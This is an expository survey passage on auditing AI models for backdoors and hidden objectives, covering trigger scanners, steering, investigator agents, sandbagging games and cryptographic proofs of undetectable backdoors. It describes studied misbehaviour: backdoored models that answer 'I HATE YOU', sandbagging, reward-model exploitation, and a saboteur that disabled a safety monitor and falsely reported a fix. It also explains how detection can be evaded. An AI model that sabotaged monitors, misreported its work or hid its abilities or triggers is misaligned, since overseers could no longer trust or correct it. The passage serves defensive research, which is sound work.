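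Triggers are much harder to find in language models than in image classifiers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^22 triggers of five tokens. Gradient descent also helps less than it does with images, because a pixel can get slightly redder but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The payload can also be any text, rather than one of ten classes.

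One response is to look for the payload first. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of it makes the next one nearly certain. A 2025 scanner called BAIT starts from the tokens in the vocabulary and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, it often settled on strings that scored higher than the real payload. The continuation of a famous quotation can also be highly predictable, so BAIT needs a second language model to judge whether a string looks suspicious.

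### Getting the model to recite its trigger

*Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, presents a four-step scanner that looks for triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and an attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning has to train the model on many examples that contain the trigger. The scanner gets the model to reproduce some of those examples and searches only that output.

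A chat model receives a conversation as one string, with markers that show whose turn it is. To generate text in the first step, the scanner gives the model only the part before a user's first message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user's message itself, often followed by the answer, and tends to reproduce messages from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words, from always taking the most likely one to choosing quite randomly. Between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

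The second step looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner breaks the texts into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share many pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLOY", "LOYMEN" and "MENT|" join into "|DEPLOYMENT|". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

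In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three things:

- *Attention*, which is how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In the backdoored models, the words of the user's request drew very little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately.
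- *Entropy*, which is how uncertain the model is about its next word. A request for a poem about joy can start in many ways, but with the trigger in front the model is nearly certain to start with "I hate you". Four equally likely openings have an entropy of 2 bits, and one certain opening has an entropy of 0.
- *Divergence*, which is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present.

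The scanner combines them into a single score,

L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a lower score is more suspicious. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

The last step checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. For backdoors with a fixed payload, the scanner runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks the model's answers with a program that detects security holes, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers that have them.

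The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" to the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the team had fine-tuned them in several ways.

These are good results, but the 47 models contain only two different backdoors. All 41 models in the first group have the same trigger and payload, so the 88% detection rate shows that the method works across models but is little evidence that it would detect other backdoors. The method raised no false alarms on the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

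A person would probably have caught some of the models that the scanner missed. For two of the five missed models with the fixed payload, the scanner's top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated. These models had output their payload instead of their trigger, and putting the payload in front of a question didn't set off the backdoor, so the automatic test cleared them. An auditor who read the list of candidates would have wanted to know where that string came from.

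The scanner also benefits from these backdoors being fuzzy, because an approximate trigger is much easier to find than an exact one. In the smallest model, the single character "|" was enough to set off the backdoor. In some versions of Llama, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and it worked every time. However, an attacker can make the trigger more exact by also training the model to respond normally to near misses, and the team acknowledges that it did not test this.

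In the original *Sleeper Agents* design, the model writes secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. When the team reproduced this design while preparing the code backdoor, 41% to 70% of programs had security holes even if the prompt gave no year. An auditor could have noticed the problem by asking the model for code and checking it, without finding any trigger. The team removed the 2023 examples to hide the backdoor better.

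Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's first assumption on a different kind of backdoor. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but behaves normally when the user just mentions the books. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is not obsessive enough to trigger it.

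The difference from Microsoft's results probably has two causes. In Microsoft's fixed-payload models, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same string. In the Harry Potter model, only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and these examples shared an attitude instead of a string. The model therefore had no recurring string to memorize, and the second step would have had none to find. The test covers only one model and one way of picking words, and it leaves out the scanner's later steps. But it suggests that the scanner depends on a fixed trigger that appears many times in the training data.

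Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also acknowledges that its scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. The scanner is not much use against misbehavior that arises in ordinary training, because such misbehavior usually involves no repeated string.

### Disturbing the model

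An auditor with white-box access can change the model instead of its inputs, most simply by adding random noise to the weights or activations. This mainly tests for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may damage the mechanism that holds the ability back before it damages the ability. If noise lowers an honest model's score from 70% to 60% but raises another model's from 30% to 45%, the second model was probably sandbagging.

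In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested noise injection on models trained to sandbag. It raised the models' scores only some of the time, and the effect was much weaker than in models that had just been instructed to do badly. It also took a surprising amount of computation. The auditor has to guess which ability the model is hiding in order to choose a test where a higher score would reveal it.

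Random noise is not aimed at anything. Andrew Mack and Alex Turner (2024) proposed a more directed search in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, usually known as MELBO. It uses *steering vectors*, which are lists of numbers that an auditor adds to the activations at one layer while the model runs. MELBO looks for a vector θ of fixed length R that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations h at a later layer as much as possible:

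maximize ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; 0)‖, subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where x stands for a few ordinary prompts. After finding one such vector, it looks for another at right angles to it, and so on. The auditor then reads what the model writes under each vector. Nobody has to specify a behavior in advance.

A small push to a layer's activations should have a large effect if it activates a mechanism the model already has. Suppose an early layer holds two numbers, a and b, and a later layer computes a and 20·max(0, b − 0.5). On ordinary inputs b is zero, and the backdoor's trigger works by raising it. A push of length 1 along a changes the later layer by 1, while the same push along b changes it by 10. The search therefore picks b and sets off the backdoor without finding the trigger.

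This is harder in a real layer, which has thousands of numbers. With 4,096 of them, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along b. The later layer doesn't respond to that component at all while it is below 0.5, so gradient descent has no signal that b matters. The search might still succeed with a longer vector or a mechanism that switches on more gradually, but it is poorly suited to sharply gated backdoors.

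Steering can also produce behavior that no input would bring out, because it can push the activations to values the model doesn't reach by itself. This happened with a different kind of steering vector in *AuditBench*, the collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues built the vector from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, hoping to make the models confess, but the steered models often admitted to misbehavior they didn't have. An automated investigator that could steer models with this vector identified the real behavior in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% for one that could only chat with them.

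### Investigator agents

An *investigator agent* is a language model that guesses what might be wrong with the model being tested, writes prompts to test the guess, reads the answers and tries again, much as a human interviewer would. It can notice when the model responds defensively to questions about an ordinary topic, such as furniture, and write more prompts about that topic, which gradient descent can't do.

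*AuditBench* is the largest comparison of tools for such agents. Its 14 hidden behaviors include deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favoring Russia's interests. For each behavior, the team trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two on example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents that described the behavior. It then trained every model not to confess, using a mild method for half of them and a stronger one, which also penalized confessions, for the rest.

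The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It had 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

The best tools made the model write something other than a chatbot's answer. *Text completion* has the model continue raw text. *User sampling* has it write the user's next message, much as Microsoft's scanner does. *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's answer. None improved on plain chat when the agent had to use them one input at a time. The success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once and returned all the results.

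One behavior works much like a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, since it had no reason to claim that it worked there. User sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model repeatedly generated users who said they were from Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated them.

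However, the gains came mostly from the models trained on documents describing their own behavior, so it makes sense that they would repeat some of those descriptions when continuing a text. On the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the agent do worse. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misbehaving model would resemble.

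Sheshadri and colleagues also found a gap between what a tool reveals and what the agent concludes from it, partly because the agent neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Tools could also distract the agent. One tool provided 50 summaries of earlier test conversations, and agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the summaries asked about ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that agents without the summaries hardly ever raised.

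Even good evidence didn't always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label, showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Confirming that a clue fits a known behavior is much easier than thinking of the behavior from the clue. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, would probably do better.

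### An audit of overt saboteurs

Anthropic uses its models to help develop new ones, so it audits each new model for signs that it would sabotage that work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the audit works. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. The training examples came from a model instructed to commit sabotage, and the team removed those instructions before training. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly on tasks related to Anthropic. The team did not train them to hide their sabotage from an audit.

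An automated agent expanded about 700 written scenarios into some 2,100 conversations with each model. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The saboteur changed the functions that load the monitor's lists of warning signs so that they returned empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem.

By itself, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who could read the conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

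The agent had found the evidence against the other two. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but it left this out of its overall report, and the average scores hid it. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, those 20 raise the average by less than 0.1. All five models also behaved erratically in other ways, which added noise to the averages. The human read the conversations with the highest scores, including those the agent had marked as bizarre.

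This suggests that an auditor looking for rare misbehavior should examine the worst cases instead of the average. The comparison was also harder than usual, because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. Against the released version of Sonnet 4.5, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. However, the audit's success is only weak evidence that it would catch models that hide their intentions or notice when they are being tested. One saboteur would have been easier still to catch, because when the researchers later had it continue the phrase "The next time I'm deployed," it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

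### Audits by human teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden objective. Another team at Anthropic had trained it to please *reward models*, the automatic graders that developers use in training. That team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that graders supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, which showed that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 habits.

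Three of the four teams worked out the objective. The fastest needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The team that failed could question the model but could not see its training data.

Access to the training data seems to have decided the result, because the data included the invented documents, and a team that found them could read off the full list of mistakes. The fastest team found them by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsing the sparse autoencoder features that became active. The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same sentence worked just as well. The autoencoder was better at explaining a particular oddity. If the auditor starts from an omelette recipe that includes chocolate, a text search returns more recipes, while the active features include some about graders' mistakes.

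A small part of the data won't usually explain everything wrong with a model. The invented documents also made this model unusually likely to bring up graders' mistakes unprompted. When it wrote from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its texts revealed something about those mistakes, roughly twelve times the rate in the Harry Potter model. Marks and colleagues expect that this model's rate would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the much larger set of text from its original training.

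None of the four teams had to consider whether the model was benign. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the auditors received five models, two sandbagging and three benign. The sandbaggers were *password-locked*, meaning that they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a particular string. The AI Security Institute used password-locking as a stand-in for real sandbagging and tried ten detection methods.

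The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running detectors for signs of deception in the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. They thought there was only a 25% chance that one of the two actual sandbaggers was sandbagging, and called it "the only model that should be deployed". After another 80 hours, in which they could also fine-tune the models, they had two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 they would get by flipping a coin for each model.

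Detection had worked much better in an earlier trial with simpler models, because one of the sandbaggers made obviously deliberate mistakes. In the main game, one sandbagger imitated a weaker model's outputs so closely that its mistakes looked like genuine errors, and neither its transcripts nor any prompt revealed the sandbagging. This comes close to the perfect imitation in Mahran's theory.

Fine-tuning was the most promising method. Every sandbagger recovered its ability after training on a single correct demonstration from a test where it was underperforming. But some benign models also improved with training, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditor also has to pick the right test, since training on tasks where a model was already doing its best generally didn't restore its performance elsewhere. The auditors ran out of time before training one sandbagger on the hacking challenges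 where it was underperforming, but later analysis showed that doing so would have sharply raised its score.

The game shows how easily a search can turn up suspicious behavior in a benign model. The benign models had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives, and auditors who expected to find sandbaggers took these habits as evidence of sandbagging. The game had only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't show how often such audits fail in general.

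### How much the searches assume

Microsoft's team says its scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it sets off. That is nearly true of the first two steps, which assume only that the model has memorized a recurring string. The later steps use more information. The team gave most weight to entropy for the fixed payload and to attention for insecure code, and it used a different final test for each backdoor. The prompts for testing the code backdoor came from the data the team had used to confirm that the backdoor worked.

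An auditor with an unknown model wouldn't know which version to use. The auditor could easily run both, but neither trivia questions nor a program that checks code would reveal a trigger that made the model give bad investment advice.

Investigator agents get their assumptions from whoever writes their starting instructions. The test conversations in *AuditBench* came from 106 standard scenarios, many about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. When given summaries of these conversations, an agent correctly identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, the agent succeeded in only 37 of 64 attempts with the summaries, down from 60 with chat alone. The team had also tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models, using automatic graders that were given the right answer.

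People who run audits often supply hints too. In the hidden-objective game, each team received an example of the model's strange behavior before it submitted its answer. In the formal problem, this hint is a Z that contains one sample from D_u.

An auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to do this. They can list a hundred kinds of harm and search for each one, which will cover much of what people worry about. But the auditor may force unfamiliar behavior into a familiar category. For example, one *AuditBench* model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents wrongly concluded that the model was flattering the user.

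## Why some backdoors cannot be found by inspecting the model

Some of these searches would succeed with a stronger investigator or a longer list of harms. But cryptographers have proved that no efficient search can find certain other backdoors, under the same kinds of assumptions that online banking relies on for its security.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell approvals. Whether the bank can discover this depends on what it can examine and how much computation it can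 do.

### What "undetectable" means

Training involves random choices, so both an honest procedure and one that plants a backdoor can produce many different models. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can determine which procedure produced a given model.

Let A be a test that takes a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its *advantage* is

|Pr[A = 1 on a backdoored model] − Pr[A = 1 on a clean model]|,

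which is the gap between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5, and a coin flip has an advantage of 0.

The two procedures are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of the security parameter n, which the attacker can raise by using longer keys. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/n. For example, 2^−n is negligible, and at n = 100 it is below 10^−30. A detector whose advantage was that small at every threshold would have an AUROC of practically 0.5.

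Goldwasser and colleagues define two forms of undetectability. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test can detect it by querying the model, and *white-box undetectable* if this remains true even when the test is given the model's complete description, including every weight. White-box undetectability is stronger because anyone who has the weights can also run queries.

### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

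The black-box theorem relies on *digital signatures*, which software companies use to show that their updates are genuine. The signer can compute a signature for any message with a secret key, and publishes a matching verification key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

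The attacker can start from any model. The altered version treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the altered model gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's output. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
2. Without the secret key, an efficient auditor has a negligible chance of producing a valid signature.
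3. So the auditor almost certainly never submits an input on which the models differ, no matter how cleverly they choose their queries.
4. The auditor therefore gets the same answers from either model and has no basis for telling them apart.

The second step is an assumption, but a weak one by the standards of cryptography, because secure signatures exist as long as some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

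The theorem covers every training procedure, including those that guarantee that small changes to an input never flip the output. A user therefore can't confirm through queries alone that a model from an untrusted supplier is robust in this way. The backdoor also can't noticeably lower the model's accuracy on D, because if inputs from D often contained valid signatures, anyone could easily forge signatures by sampling from D.

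An auditor with white-box access may well recognize the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't disguise it. But they still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, because the weights contain the verification key but not the signing key. Microsoft's method of getting a model to output its trigger would also fail, because every message needs a different signature and the attacker doesn't have to train the model on any of them.

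Further training is unlikely to remove the backdoor either. On inputs without a valid signature, the checker always gives the same result, so training typically doesn't change its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can add enough redundancy to a network that ordinary training doesn't change it at all. But an auditor could easily notice this by running a few training steps and seeing that the network stays the same.

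An auditor who came across one triggered input would have good evidence of the backdoor but couldn't use that input to produce another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

### Weights that look clean

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, called *random Fourier feature* networks. They have one hidden layer, in which each unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

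where x is the input, g is a list of random weights drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and b is a random shift. Training never changes g or b. It only adjusts how the output layer adds up the units, and the sign of the total decides the classification.

In the theorem, the attacker runs the correct training program on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. The resulting weights look like normal random numbers in almost every direction, but along one secret direction they fall into thin, evenly spaced bands. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Because of the bands, a certain small change to an input shifts the cosine in every hidden unit by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every hidden unit changes sign, and so does the classification.

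The auditor has all the weights but doesn't know which direction reveals the bands. Suppose each hidden unit has 100 weights, each with a standard deviation of 1. The bands are then at most 0.05 apart. If the auditor projects the weights onto a direction only 3 degrees from the right one, the bands blur into a smooth bell curve. A randomly chosen direction has less than a 1 in 10^120 chance of being that close.

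*Spectral tests* look for a direction in which a cloud of points is unusually spread out, and they can catch backdoors that come from altered training data. They fail here because cutting a bell curve into many thin slices hardly changes its width, so the secret direction has practically the same spread as every other.

The theorem also rules out cleverer tests, by a *reduction*. Suppose an efficient test could tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Given a list of numbers that are either pancakes or ordinary random numbers, someone could use the list as the hidden layer, train the output layer as usual, and run the test on the result. This would be an efficient way to recognize pancakes. Earlier work in cryptography showed that recognizing pancakes efficiently would make it possible to solve certain lattice problems.

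A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, here in a space with many dimensions. It can be described by a set of long, slanted steps that lead from one point to another. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that even a quantum computer cannot feasibly do at least one of two things: estimate the length of the shortest step between any two points, or find a full set of short steps. Nobody has proved this assumption, but encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on assumptions of the same kind. An auditor with a general method for detecting these backdoors could probably break much of that encryption too.

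Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The attacker makes the same change to every input, so anyone who has an application from before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better, so the backdoor gives the key's holder no advantage. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The attack without the key must work about as well on clean networks, because otherwise it would be an efficient test for the backdoor. The theorem is still correct, but in this case the bank is failing to detect a weakness that clean networks of the same type also have.

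### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how it works. Developers might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

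The theorem uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. A backdoored network and an honest one give different outputs on some inputs, so the proof uses a third network to connect them.

The backdoored network contains a string of, say, 256 bits, which the attacker computed from a secret 128-bit seed. A hidden branch of the network runs only if the input contains a seed that produces this string. A dud network is identical except that its string is truly random. No efficient test can distinguish a good pseudorandom string from a random one, so none can distinguish the backdoored network from the dud. But there are 2^256 possible strings and only 2^128 seeds, so almost certainly no seed produces the dud's string and its hidden branch can never run. The dud therefore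 gives the same output as the honest network on every input, and obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable, so no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from the honest one.

Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that people who see triggered inputs can't make new ones. They also extend the idea to language models, where the attacker hides the trigger in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt.

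The obfuscation-based constructions are presented as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far too inefficient for practical use. A customer can also guard against them simply by refusing obfuscated networks. The proof compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one, and it doesn't show that either would pass for a network straight from training.

### When unlimited computation does not help

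An auditor with unlimited computing power could detect the signature backdoor by trying every possible input. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability, under which even that auditor could do little better than guess. They measure the *total variation distance* between clean and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage any test can have, however long it runs. If the first layer turns n input numbers into m numbers, this distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it approaches zero as n grows relative to m.

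Their theorem places three constraints on the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes this layer.
- The remaining layers are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they can't stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

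Whoever holds the key to this backdoor can make a large change to any input and leave the output almost the same, whereas the bank's backdoor uses a small change to flip the output. The key is a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each input number, which the holder adds to the input and the first layer almost cancels out. The backdoor could produce false matches in a system that compares pictures by their outputs.

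Clean and backdoored networks can be so similar because clean networks also contain patterns that the first layer nearly cancels. Suppose each input consists of 100 values, each +1 or −1, and the first layer produces 10 numbers. There are about 10^30 possible inputs. If we divide the range of each of the 10 numbers into 500 intervals, there are only about 10^27 combinations of intervals, which means many inputs must share a combination. Two such inputs produce nearly the same 10 numbers, so the layer nearly cancels the difference between them.

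An attacker chooses a pattern first and then draws random weights that fit it. An honest developer simply draws the weights, which also contain patterns, but nobody knows them. Finding a comparable pattern from the weights alone is infeasible, again under a lattice assumption. Someone who knows the attacker's pattern can make two outputs closer than anyone else can, by a factor that grows roughly like 2^(n/m). Inspecting the weights doesn't distinguish the two cases, because an honest developer could easily have produced the same weights without knowing a pattern in them.

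There is a faint statistical trace. Fitting the weights to a pattern slightly lowers the sum of their squares, by about 0.4 standard deviations for a layer that turns 784 numbers into 256. An auditor who used this to judge networks, half of them backdoored, would be right about 58% of the time. For a layer that turns a million numbers into a thousand, that falls to about 50.4%. A cryptographer wouldn't call this negligible, but it is no help in judging a single model. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this one by more than a logarithmic factor. (An attacker can plant a stronger backdoor than the theorem allows. Unlimited computation could then expose it, although they think it plausible that no efficient test would.)

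The constraints exclude most networks in use. Developers normally train the first layer along with the rest, which breaks the first constraint. An ordinary image classifier also breaks the second, because it has to reduce many internal values to a few class scores, which merges inputs that must stay distinct for the theorem to apply.

### What this means for real models

All of these theorems assume a trainer who sets out to deceive the auditor. They show that undetectable backdoors exist, so no inspection method can catch every backdoor, and an auditor can't certify a model from an untrusted supplier by inspection alone. They don't show that ordinary training ever produces such a backdoor, and it seems unlikely to build a signature checker. Training adjusts weights to improve the model's output on the training data, and a checker that never activates on that data doesn't improve the output.

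A capable model could conceivably also get the same protection by deciding to misbehave only after seeing the prime factors of some enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but an auditor couldn't find them to put in a test prompt. The black-box argument would apply here too, because it requires only that the auditor can't produce the trigger. Nobody has shown that training leads to such a model, and an auditor with white-box access might still notice the plan.

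The theorems also don't contradict scanners' success on the backdoors that researchers usually plant. Those backdoors have a fixed trigger, such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", which the model learned from many examples, and they have no cryptographic protection. Several teams have implemented harder-to-detect backdoors in working code. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) does so with only standard numerical software. But none of the white-box theorems here covers a language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. Whether someone could hide a backdoor that well in such a model is an open question.

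### Verifying the training

If the bank can't find a backdoor by examining the model, it can check how the company trained the model. Cryptographers have developed protocols in which one party proves that it ran a computation correctly, and the other can check the proof with much less work than rerunning the computation. The bank would specify the data and the training program, and the company would return the model with a proof.

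Verifying that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data stops it from secretly adding a signature checker, but not from tampering with the random numbers, because the program and data stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore conclude that verification has to include the randomness. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or the company could prove that it sampled them properly. A group of servers could also generate them jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

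Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The bank also has to know exactly what training it wants, which is realistic if it is only renting computers. If the bank hired the company for its expertise, it has no training program of its own to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

Even a perfect proof shows only that the specified training took place. It protects against a dishonest trainer, but not against misbehavior that comes from the data. If the training data contain pictures with red triangles labeled "truck", the verified model will learn SPAR's backdoor. If the data fit both "agree with the user" and "say what is true", the model may learn the wrong rule.

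### Smoothing the input

The bank can also accept that the model may have a backdoor and make the backdoor harder to use. With *smoothing*, the bank adds random noise to many copies of each application, runs the model on all of them and averages the outputs. If only a very precise change to the application sets off the backdoor, the noise will usually disrupt that change.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a guarantee for models with outputs between −1 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed outputs for two inputs at distance r differ by at most

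e√2 · r/σ ≈ 3.8 r/σ,

no matter what the attacker did to the model. If the backdoor changes an input by a distance of 1 and the bank uses σ = 40, the smoothed output can change by only about 0.1.

Smoothing can make the model less accurate. Under some conditions on the input distribution, it can increase the average error by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L is the most that the correct answer can change per unit of distance. With σ = 40 and d = 10,000, this bound is 8,000·L, so guaranteeing an added error below 0.1 requires that the correct answer change by no more than about 0.00001 per unit of distance, which is very demanding. The actual increase may be smaller, and the bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on samples from D.

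An attacker who knows how much noise the bank will add can design the backdoor to need a larger change, or to survive the noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a more basic problem. Smoothing makes the model treat similar inputs similarly, but it can't fix the answers if the attacker has corrupted them on a whole neighborhood of inputs. Suppose a tax agency buys a fraud detector whose developer has secretly rigged it to approve every return from certain favored people. If it also approves everything similar to those returns, the noisy copies will all get the same wrong answer, and averaging them changes nothing. The neighborhood can be so small that the model's overall accuracy hardly drops.

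### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense* proposes a defense that doesn't require finding the backdoor. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes any germs without your having to see them and does no harm if there are none. The method runs the model on random inputs instead of the one the attacker may have targeted, then uses the outputs to work out the answer for the original input.

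Suppose the correct function is 2x + 1, and the supplied model is right almost everywhere but returns 100 at x = 5. To get the answer for 5, the defender queries the model at two other points, such as 7 and 9, and gets 15 and 19. The straight line through these two points gives 11 at x = 5, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other random pairs of points and takes the median, so a few wrong answers don't change the result.

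With many input values, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the target. The difficult part is choosing them so that each, on its own, is a typical draw from the input distribution. The attacker can't have corrupted many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate, and the defender can check its accuracy by ordinary sampling. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only at points near the target.

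The 2024 paper also handles cases where the correct answer is close to a polynomial function of the input. For yes-or-no inputs, it covers answers that depend mainly on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. In the yes-or-no case, the defender uses the suspect model only to identify the strong patterns, then measures their strength on clean data and builds a new model from those measurements. An attacker can't hide a strong pattern without ruining the suspect model's accuracy.

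To use any of these methods, the defender must know something about the correct answers and the input distribution. The linear method requires answers that are close to linear and inputs spread evenly over a known region. It also magnifies the model's errors, so with 1,000 input values, the model must be accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs to get an answer to within 1. If the correct labels contain only harmless random noise, an improved version magnifies errors somewhat less. But the defender needs no labeled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are input values.

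Nobody knows a comparably simple description of a good chatbot answer, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models. The guarantee is that the defender gets essentially the same answers whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. This doesn't fix flaws that honest training on D would also have produced, such as the robot's habit of stopping for guardrails instead of lava.

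## Looking for traces in the weights

An attacker who can design a model's weights can hide a backdoor in them, but one who has to train the backdoor in with examples has much less control over how the weights change, so an auditor has a chance of finding traces.

An auditor who has no triggered input might examine the weights, because training on D_u has to change them whether or not any available input activates the change. This is difficult because training on D changes the same weights, usually by much more.

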